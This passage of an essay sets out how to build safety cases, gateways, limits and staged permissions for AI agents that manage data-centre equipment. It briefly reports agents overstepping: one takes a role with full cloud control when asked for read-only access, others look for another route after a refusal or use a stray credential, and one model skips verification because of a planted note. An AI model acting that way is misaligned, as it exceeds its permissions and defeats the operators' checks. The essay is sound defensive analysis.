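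Typed commands remove the risk of clicking on a row that has just moved, but they don't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong server, because a deletion command with the wrong serial number is still validly formed. A programming interface can also lack protections that the screen provides, such as the dashboard's 48-hour delay in the PocketOS case.

Lin and colleagues compared GUI agents only with each other, so their test doesn't measure how much safer typed commands would be in DCIM software. The engineering case for typed commands is still strong, because a gateway can enforce a rule about "outlet 7" much more reliably than a rule about clicks at a point on the screen. An operator could let the agent read any screen but require it to send every control command through the gateway. For old equipment that can be controlled only through a screen, it may be safest to let the agent read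 the screen and have staff do the clicking.

An agent should have only the permissions its job requires. One that reports on power needs an account that can read PDUs but not switch them. An agent that retires test servers could have an account limited to a list of those servers that a person has checked against the racks. The agent must not be able to widen its own permissions. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

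Blocking one way of carrying out an operation may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way after a refusal. An agent that can't switch off a server's power outlet might force the server off through its management controller, or shut down the virtual machines on it. The restriction therefore has to cover every account, interface and stored password that the agent could use to produce the same effect.

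### Limits, delays and fresh readings

A limit on the number of machines per operation contains mistakes that get past the other checks. Suppose the gateway lets an agent switch off at most k servers at once and then makes it wait w minutes before the next group. If staff stop the agent T minutes after the first group, the number of servers affected is

k × (1 + ⌊T/w⌋),

where ⌊T/w⌋ means T divided by w, rounded down. With groups of five, a ten-minute wait and a mistake that staff discover after 25 minutes, the agent switches off 15 servers. Without a limit, it could have switched off all 300 on a wrong list.

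The limit has to apply to the agent's total actions, or the agent could avoid it by splitting a job into several requests. It should also apply to all agents combined, because ten agents that each switch off five servers do as much harm as one that switches off 50. A second limit can keep a minimum amount of equipment working, as Amazon's tool did after the 2017 outage. Anthropic says its classifier once stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster). A numerical limit would have blocked that operation without requiring a judgement about its purpose.

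Waiting between groups helps only if the damage becomes visible during the wait. It works well for a power-off, which sets off alarms at once, and badly for a firmware fault that appears three weeks later.

An operator could delay deletion by shutting down a retired server two weeks before erasing its disks, much as Atlassian planned to suspend sites for 14 days before deleting them. A machine that runs only the year-end accounts needs a longer delay, or confirmation from its owner that nobody uses it.

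Before each control command, the gateway should also check the current state of the equipment, because the agent's last screenshot may be out of date. For example, it could allow the command to switch off PDU A only if feed B is working, the combined load is below 8 kilowatts, no technician has an open job on B, and every reading is less than ten seconds old. If the software collects readings only every five minutes, the gateway has to request new ones or refuse the command.

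A safeguard should also refuse an action when it lacks the evidence to judge it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In their main configuration, the system blocks both violations and unknowns. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe effects that actually happened from 43.3% to 5.0%, although the tests again used office tasks.

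Fresh readings can't remove the risk completely, because feed B might fail in the half second between the check and the command. Only a control at the equipment can react to that failure.

### Interlocks and Google's automated cooling

An interlock prevents a dangerous operation while a stated condition holds. A pump controller might block a command to stop the last running pump while the servers are producing heat. Some electrical switchboards use a trapped key. A technician can remove the key from one switch only when that switch is open, and needs the key to close another. An agent can't bypass either device through persuasion, and neither device depends on the records in the management software.

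An interlock protects only against the conditions its designer thought of. For example, the pump controller would not stop an agent from raising the water temperature too far. Staff may also bypass an interlock for maintenance and forget to restore it, so the agent should lose its permission for that equipment while the bypass is active. An interlock that looks up a field in the DCIM database is much weaker, because an agent or a careless staff member can change the field. A padlock on the isolating switch remains the proper protection for people working on the equipment.

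Google's automated cooling is an example of an AI system with limited authority. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. In August 2018, they announced a version that controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded options whose predicted results were too uncertain, then chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. The system checked these settings against limits the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked them against its own limits before applying them. Operators could end AI control at any time and return to the ordinary automatic rules.

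Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. It said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes further trials at two facilities outside Google, where a related system saved about 9% and 13%. Jim Gao, who had worked on Google's system, later co-founded Phaidra, one of the companies that now sell AI control of cooling.

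The savings are little evidence of what GUI agents can do, because Google's system adjusted a fixed set of numbers and didn't have to navigate menus. But the same division of authority can be used with GUI agents. An agent could propose a new cooling setpoint, and the local controller could reject values outside 20 to 26 °C and move toward accepted ones by at most half a degree at a time. If the agent typed 32 instead of 22, the controller would reject it. If it typed 25 instead of 22, the hall would warm slowly, giving staff time to notice.

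### Two checks and one false record

An operator might hope to make an agent safe by adding a guardrail model and a human reviewer. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action 1% of the time, the model misses 20% of the wrong actions, and the person misses 10% of those that remain. The share of all proposed actions that are wrong and go ahead is then

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002,

or 0.02%, which is two in every 10,000.

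Multiplying these rates assumes that the person and the model miss errors independently. That assumption fails if both rely on the same false record. For example, the software might list outlet 7 as supplying a retired test server when it actually supplies the order database. If the agent proposes to switch off outlet 7, the guardrail model allows it because the action appears to match the instruction. The dialog then shows the person the test server's name, so the person approves and the database loses power.

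Let p be the rate of wrong actions, f the share of them that rest on a false record, and m and h the miss rates of the model and the person for other errors. If a false record always deceives both checks, the rate of wrong actions that go ahead is

p × [f + (1 − f) × m × h].

With f at one half, this is

0.01 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.10] = 0.0051,

or about 0.51%. That is 51 in every 10,000 actions, more than 25 times as many as before. Better versions of the same checks would barely help. Halving both miss rates would bring the result down only to about 0.50%. A new check that caught 80% of the errors based on false records would reduce it to about 0.11%, even if it caught nothing else.

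The rates are invented, and the 10% miss rate for the human reviewer may be too low. If reviewers missed 86% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the first result would rise from 0.02% to about 0.17%, even without any false records.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, used a simulated power grid to test how false evidence affects a program that checks an agent's requests. The agent asks to let solar installations feed more power into the grid, which is unsafe if it pushes the voltage too high. The checking program predicts the voltage from the same measurements and records that the agent uses. It approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the evidence was correct and 95% when an attacker falsified the measurements from the solar installations.

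Accidental errors in the records are closer to the outlet example. Most grids have three sets of live conductors, called phases, and the records show which one each installation uses. When a record named the wrong phase, the checking program approved 42% of the unsafe requests. Xia then added readings from separate electricity meters and a small trial change to test whether the voltage responded as predicted. Together these reduced the figure to 12%.

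The 42% also shows that a false record doesn't always get past a check, so the 0.51% is a worst case. If false records got past the two checks 42% of the time, the result would be about 0.22%, and at 12% it would be about 0.07%. A power grid isn't a data centre, so these figures only show how the result changes with that rate.

Independent evidence is harder to find than it seems. Xia's meter readings were correct, but the records linking each meter to a phase contained the same error. In a data centre, a PDU can correctly report that outlet 7 is supplying 400 watts, while the software attaches the wrong server's name to that reading. The live load shown in an approval dialog therefore doesn't prove which machine will be switched off.

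A version of Xia's trial change could reveal the error. Before cutting the power, the system could connect to the test server over the network, confirm its serial number and shut it down in an orderly way. The current at the recorded outlets should then fall sharply. If outlet 7 continues to supply 400 watts, it probably feeds a different machine, and the gateway should not switch it off. The trial causes almost no extra disruption, because the test server had to go off anyway.

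Such a check should be compulsory. In Xia's tests, Claude models with access to the independent meters usually consulted them without being told to. But when the data included a note that verification wasn't necessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. When Xia applied the independent check to the agents' decisions from outside, it removed every violation the note had caused. In a later test, agents that could call the complete checking program as a tool nearly always did so, and making it compulsory didn't reduce violations further. The program itself had approved almost all the remaining failures.

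Xia's check also rejected 22% of the safe requests, although all of these were chosen to be close to the voltage limit. An operator would need staff to handle such refusals and would have to resist switching off the check when it delays a job.

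## What a safety case must show

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the agent can't switch a power outlet". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result, a log or a list of permissions. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim it supports.

Suppose an engineer logs in with the agent's account and sends 50 "off" commands to outlets in a test rack, and the software refuses them all. This supports the claim that the agent cannot switch the outlets off, if it has no other way to reach them. If a colleague then finds an administrator's password stored on the same computer, the argument fails even though the test results are still correct. Engineers call such a finding a defeater. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have been a defeater.

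British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. AI agents have no established equivalent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes working towards graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. It lists evidence that could support a safety claim, including hazard analysis, monitors that run alongside the agent, fallback procedures and tests showing that the agent stays within critical limits. Until a certification scheme exists, each operator has to decide how much evidence is enough.

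### One agent in one hall

Suppose a company wants an agent to retire servers in hall 2, which holds about 4,000 of them. The company replaces 50 a month. The agent is not allowed to switch power.

1. The server's owner signs a request that gives the serial number and confirms a final backup.
2. The agent finds the server's record, changes its status to "retiring" and writes a work order.
3. The software holds the order for a day, during which staff can cancel it.
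4. A technician checks the serial number on the machine, shuts it down in an orderly way and leaves it off for two weeks.
5. If nobody has missed the server, staff erase its disks and take it out of the rack. The agent then archives the record, which hides it without deleting it.

The safety case must also specify the version of the management software, the AI model and its instructions, and the hours when the agent may work. In this example, the agent works only on weekdays, when people who know how to restart a server are on site.

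The safety case must list the excluded operations as carefully as the permitted ones. The agent may not switch power outlets on or off, shut down or restart machines, erase disks, update firmware, change cooling or alarms, permanently delete records, or change anything in another hall. Each exclusion is a claim that needs evidence. An instruction telling the agent not to perform these operations is poor evidence, and a gateway that refuses the commands is much better.

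The company then has to choose a level of risk. Suppose it allows at most 1 in 10,000 retirements to end with staff shutting down a server that somebody still needs. At 600 retirements a year, that is about one wrong shutdown every 17 years. If a wrong shutdown costs $500,000, the average cost is $50 per retirement, or $30,000 a year. At an error rate of 1%, the average cost would be $3 million a year, which is probably far more than the agent saves. Erasing data that somebody still needs would be worse than a shutdown, so the company would set a stricter limit for erasure and argue separately that it meets that limit, using the two-week wait and the final backup.

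Somebody with the right authority has to accept this risk in writing. The head of data-centre operations can accept it for the hall, but if the order database goes down, the sales department loses the orders, so its director should sign too. The agent's vendor and the project team shouldn't be the ones to accept the risk, because they benefit from approval while others bear most of the loss. The acceptance should expire, perhaps after a year, so that somebody has to review the case.

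### Hazards, targets and requests

The safety case must show that the company has identified the important hazards, including those that appear late. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a risk register that links each thing an agent can do to a risk and an example. For this agent, one entry would be "archive a record". If the agent archives the record of a server that is still in the rack, the server's power would look free, which could lead to an overload months later. An extra column for how long each error could stay hidden would show whether the company keeps backups long enough.

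The best evidence for this claim is a register of every operation the agent's account allows, written by the technicians, planners and service owners who work with the hall. For each operation, they should ask what would happen if the agent performed it on the wrong object, at the wrong time or twice. The claim would fail if the register missed even one operation or one automatic link between systems. For example, a monitoring system might turn off a server's alarms when the server's status changes to "retiring". If nobody knew about this link, the agent could mark the wrong server as "retiring" and turn off the alarms on one that is still in use.

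A second claim is that the agent retires the intended machine. The company can support this with tests on servers that have nearly identical names or swapped positions, and with records of technicians scanning the serial number before each shutdown. If technicians skipped the scan on a third of the jobs, the claim fails, even if every server retired so far was the right one. It also fails if owners have been copying serial numbers from the wrong record into their requests.

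The request must also be genuine and cover what the agent does. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, warned about an incident in which an agent acted against its user's intentions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list. This completed the task, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it, and the agent couldn't reverse it. An agent retiring servers might similarly cancel another team's maintenance booking because the booking blocks the work order.

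A gateway can prevent much of this by refusing any record change that isn't necessary for an open request for that serial number. The tests should include requests from people who don't own the server, requests that the owner has withdrawn, and instructions hidden in a comment field. If the agent's account can create or approve requests, the claim fails, because the agent could authorise its own changes.

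### Checks, recovery and the stop button

If several checks depend on the same record, an error in that record can make them far less effective together than their separate miss rates suggest. An engineer can look for this by tracing the information each check uses back to its source. For example, the gateway might compare the request with the DCIM record, the technician might read a label printed from DCIM, and the owner might have chosen the server from a monthly DCIM report. All three checks would then accept the same DCIM error.

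Better evidence comes from the maker's serial plate, the server's reply over the network, or traffic data showing that nobody has used the server for 30 days. To test whether the checks are independent, an engineer can swap the records of two machines in a test rack and see whether any person or automated check catches the error. If even one false entry gets past all the checks, the claim that they are independent fails.

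The next claim is that a mistake does limited harm and that staff can recover from it. In this example, the gateway allows five new work orders a day, with no more than one per service. The evidence should include timed drills in which staff restart a retired server and its application and restore its record without erasing later edits. The drills should cover the night shift, because shutting down a server in the afternoon may not cause trouble until a job runs at two in the morning.

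A drill can also reveal that backups expire too soon. If the company keeps backups for 14 days and erases a server's disks 14 days after shutting it down, the last backup expires on the day of the erasure. If the server only runs the month-end accounts, people might not have missed it by then. Keeping the final backup for 90 days after the erasure would fix this at little cost.

Operators must also be able to stop the agent without leaving work half done. If somebody stops it after it has changed a server's status but before it has written the work order, the server's alarms could be off while nobody is working on it. Before a job starts, the gateway can block it and alert a person, as Nowaczyk recommends. For a job in progress, the gateway also needs a plan for finishing or reversing each step.

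The gateway should carry out this plan itself, because the agent may be what has gone wrong. Testers can interrupt the agent at every step by pressing stop, disconnecting the network, shutting down the model or cancelling the agent's login. Khan and colleagues also call for guaranteed response times, such as stopping all new commands within two seconds. The claim fails if queued commands still run after the stop, or if cancelling the login also prevents the gateway from cleaning up.

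### How much testing a rare failure needs

Most of these claims involve rare errors, and a successful trial run says surprisingly little about those. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by choosing the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is approximately

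p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At 50 operations a month, that would be six errors a year. The agent may well do better, but the trials don't show that it will. InfraMind had only 30 runs on each product, so even a perfect score there would have left room for an error rate of about 10%.

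Showing that the agent meets the company's limit of 1 error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error, or 50 years at 600 retirements a year. With one error in n trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so one error in 300 trials would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers can't fix the cause and still count the other 299 trials as clean, because the fix may have changed how the agent would handle them.

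The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Retiring the same test server 300 times would mostly show that the agent can retire that server. A trial counts as error-free only after somebody has checked for errors, which for a rack record means comparing it with the rack. If the company checks its racks once a year, some of last month's trials may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

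### Planting errors on purpose

Fault injection can reduce the amount of testing. Engineers deliberately introduce errors and observe whether the safeguards catch them, so they don't have to wait for the agent to make rare mistakes by itself. The probability of a wrong shutdown is

P = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent writes a work order for the wrong server, and b is the chance that such an order gets past the gateway, the day's delay and the technician.

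Suppose the agent writes 300 orders without choosing a wrong server, and the safeguards then stop 300 out of 300 deliberately wrong orders. Both a and b are then at most about 1%, so P is at most about 1 in 10,000. The company has met its limit with 600 trials instead of 30,000. Strictly, it can be only 90% confident that both bounds hold, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 370 trials of each kind would raise that confidence to 95%.

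The calculation depends on planting errors the agent would actually make. A gateway will reject random serial numbers every time, so 300 such rejections would prove very little. The planted orders should name the server in the next slot, a machine with a similar name, or one whose owner has withdrawn the request. Some should rely on a false record that looks normal. If the agent's real errors are harder to catch than the planted ones, b is higher than the test estimate.

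The technicians shouldn't know which orders are false, or they will check more carefully than usual. In a live hall, a technician who believes a false order could shut down machines that are in use, so the company should run the test on a rack of retired machines or have a supervisor stop the technician before the shutdown. At half an hour each, 370 false orders would take 185 hours of technicians' time, which is expensive but costs much less than one outage at the assumed price.

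### Simulated halls and human operators

Testers can run the agent through 30,000 simulated retirements in a reasonable time, but the 3/n bound then applies only to the simulation. If the simulated screens never change while the agent is processing them, a perfect result is no evidence that the agent will click the right row after the rows have moved. Khan and colleagues recommend a "scenario bank", a collection of test situations based on the risk register. For this agent, it could include swapped records, a late alarm, a lost connection just after a save, and an approved list with one server that is back in use.

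*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends an order for these tests. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The document suggests starting on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. More realistic tests then include "hardware in the loop", such as a real PDU connected to a simulated hall. The system should enter production only after enough testing elsewhere.

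The company could also replay last year's 600 requests, showing the agent the screens as they were at the time, and compare its choices with what staff later found in the racks. This is faster than waiting for new requests and more realistic than inventing them, but it can't show how the agent would respond if its own action changed the next screen.

An agent that makes mistakes may still be safer than the people who do the job now. The outage surveys don't include people's error rate per operation, so the company would have to measure it. It should give staff and the agent the same requests, software, time limits and planted faults. Both should also work behind the same gateway, since the gateway would catch people's mistakes too and the company could install it without buying an agent.

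Planted faults are a better basis than ordinary work for comparing the agent with people, because errors in ordinary work are too rare. If people notice 70% of the planted faults and the agent notices 50%, the company would need about 90 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ordinary work, it would need about 4,700 tasks from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%.

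An agent can be less safe than human technicians even if its average error rate is similar. Different technicians tend to make different mistakes on different days, but an agent may repeat the same misunderstanding in every job until somebody stops it. The company should therefore compare how much harm the agent and the technicians could each do on their worst day, as well as their average error rates.

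### Widening the agent's authority in stages

The company can give the agent its permissions in stages. Nowaczyk suggests starting with simulators or read-only access, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. The table applies this approach to hall 2. Its numbers come from the example's risk limit and aren't an official standard.

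| Authority | What the agent may do | Conditions for entry | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View records and readings | The account refuses every attempted change | Staff compare a sample of its reports with the racks |
| Recommend | Draft work orders for a person to enter | Reports are accurate, including when readings are old or missing | Staff log every correction and the reason |
| Act on restorable records | Change a status, issue an order with a one-day hold, archive a record | 370 drafts with no wrong server, 370 planted errors all stopped, successful recovery and stop tests | Staff compare each day's changes with the requests and check a sample of racks |
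| Act on equipment | Shut down one listed test server at a time through the gateway | A new safety case, fresh readings, tested interlocks and staff on site | Automatic stop if a load or alarm changes unexpectedly |

The worked case covers the first three levels of authority. Its evidence can't justify letting the agent act on equipment, because b includes a technician's check that wouldn't happen if the agent shut down the server itself. Even the fourth row doesn't include switching power outlets, which would need its own hazard analysis, tests and limits.

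At 50 requests a month, collecting 370 live drafts would take more than seven months. Replaying old requests could shorten this. A draft counts as correct only if somebody checks the serial number or confirms afterwards that the right machine was switched off, not just because a person approved it.

The monitoring can also produce so many false alarms that people ignore it. CISA and its partners recommend comparing false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Suppose six of the year's 600 orders are wrong and the gateway flags all six, but also flags 2% of the correct orders. That adds about 12 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the 18 alarms are false. Staff could manage 18 alarms a year, but if they got 18 an hour with the same share false, they would quickly start dismissing them without checking.

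If the agent retires even one wrong server, the company should limit it to making recommendations until somebody has found the cause. CISA and its partners recommend deciding in advance when performance is bad enough to return to systems without AI, and they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. To keep its staff in practice, the company could have them handle five of each month's 50 retirements, and it could compare their results with the agent's.

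### When the case stops being valid

A change to the agent can invalidate the tests even if nobody changes the data hall. Khan and colleagues criticise the assumption that a certified system will continue to behave responsibly. Al-Refai and colleagues point to car safety, where engineers define the conditions a system is designed for and make it fall back to safe behaviour outside those conditions.

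In hall 2, the company should suspend the agent's permission to act after any of these changes:

- a new model, new instructions or new notes in the agent's memory;
- an update to the management software or its screen layout;
- wider permissions, or a new connection to another system;
- different work, such as another hall or a new type of server;
- a change to the gateway, the technician's check or the backup period.

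Not every test has to be repeated after a suspension. The old value of *a* is useless for a new model, because the agent may choose different servers. The evidence for *b* lasts longer, since the gateway and the technicians haven't changed, although the new model may make errors that nobody planted in the tests. A safety case that relies mainly on the gateway is therefore easier to keep up to date than one that relies on the model's good judgement.

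AI developers release new models every few months, while 370 live drafts take more than seven months, so an operator who tested only on live work might never finish before the model changed. The contract should therefore let the operator keep a fixed version and require the vendor to give notice of any change. CISA and its partners also recommend that operators keep control over switching AI features on and off.

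### What CISA and its partners advise

The agencies' 2025 guidance covers building management systems and fire controls as well as factory equipment. It therefore applies to a data centre's cooling plant and switchgear, but mostly not to a DCIM product that only keeps records. Many products both keep records and control equipment, so whether the guidance applies depends more on the agent's permissions than on the product's name.

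The agencies' strictest statement, which concerns reliability, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. An agent that judges whether a panel is safe to energise is clearly making such a decision, while one that chooses which record to archive is not. Even a perfect success rate on desktop tasks would not answer the agencies' objection to the first agent.

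The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, because problems may grow before operators notice them. They prefer operators to push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in. A GUI agent that clicks through a live control screen can't work this way, although one that reads exported records can. A gateway that accepts only a few typed commands would at least make the way into the network much narrower.

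The agencies recommend giving the AI its own identity in logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. If the agent uses a technician's login, an investigator can't tell whether the agent or the technician archived a record, and the company can't count the agent's errors. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify acceptable error rates. It is good evidence of what security authorities consider prudent, but complying with it doesn't by itself support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000.

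Six agencies followed in May 2026 with guidance specific to agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the agencies as calling human oversight an essential prerequisite.

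A reader could object that retiring servers isn't low-risk, because the job ends with erased disks. The company would answer that the agent only writes an order, which anyone on the staff can cancel within a day, and that a person checks the machine before touching it. That answer depends on how reliably technicians do the check. If the log shows that they routinely skip it, the agent should still only make recommendations under the agencies' advice.

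### Is the agent a "safety component" under EU law?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines place a system in this category only if it is intended as a safety component, it serves the management or operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Because the last condition depends on the organisation, the same agent could be high-risk in one data centre and not in another.

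The hardest condition to judge is whether the agent is a safety component. The Act's general definition, which the Austrian regulator RTR reproduces, includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. An agent that can energise a panel or stop a cooling pump seems to meet the second criterion. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also says that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose.

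Some of the European Commission's examples also support classifying a powerful agent as high-risk. The Commission lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. It excludes a system that warns electricity-grid staff about possible outages, partly because that system doesn't act by itself and a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. An agent with permission to switch power can act by itself and cause an outage. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement doesn't rule out a high-risk classification, so an agent that needs a person's approval could still be high-risk.

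The case against classification relies on a narrower description of safety components in critical infrastructure, found in Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act. It describes them as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*). An agent that could cut the power by mistake would fall outside this description because, although dangerous, it has no protective role. The Commission's draft examples also exclude AI for managing trouble tickets and optimising networks, and a work order to retire a server looks much like a trouble ticket.

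The agent in hall 2 is therefore very unlikely to be a safety component. A general DCIM agent that can switch power is harder to classify, but probably also falls outside Annex III if its purpose is ordinary operations. That would change if the operator used it to control fire suppression or to supervise the protective shutdown of overheating equipment. McCann FitzGerald lists controlling or supervising another system's safety function among the six functions that bring a system within the category.

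Annex III classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, so an agent that can cut power to a data hall may escape duties that apply to a much narrower fire-alarm controller. Falling outside the category therefore says very little about whether an agent is safe, because a safety case has to cover everything the agent can do.

The classification also remains uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines appear not to have been finalised as of late November 2026.

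The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending regulation that took effect in July postponed them from 2 August 2026. High-risk systems already in use before the new date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although McCann FitzGerald notes that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator could therefore run an unchanged agent for years without these duties, but models change every few months, so it may be hard to argue that the design has stayed the same.

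### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A long safety case can reassure people without reducing risk. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on it would have uncovered the fire risk and prevented the loss.

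The review found that the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document this belief. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were complete. An operator could easily make the same mistake with an agent that has retired servers for six months without a known error. At 50 a month, that is 300 retirements, and even if somebody has checked them all, the true error rate could still be 1%.

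The risk of empty paperwork may be greater with AI, because a language model can write 200 convincing pages about its own safeguards in an afternoon. A polished document may therefore no longer be even weak evidence that somebody spent time on the problem.

The best reply to this objection is to have somebody outside the project try to disprove the claims, with access to the logs, a budget for tests and the authority to delay approval. In hall 2, this person could swap two records without telling the project team, send a request from the wrong owner, or stop the agent halfway through a job. Their fee or promotion shouldn't depend on whether the agent is approved.

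A formally independent challenger can still do the job badly. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, had failed to do its job properly. The challenger should therefore have to report the tests they ran and the defeaters they found, including any that the project team disputes. The managers who accept the risk should read that report before they sign, and hear directly from the challenger about any unresolved objection.

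Challenging the safety case can also become a formality if the same person repeats the same tests every year. Operators can check for this by occasionally planting a flaw in the case, such as a backup that expires before the disks are erased, and seeing whether the challenger finds it. Keeping the case short also helps. If the argument for hall 2 fits on ten pages, a technician can read it during a shift and point out that the serial plates on the older servers have worn off.
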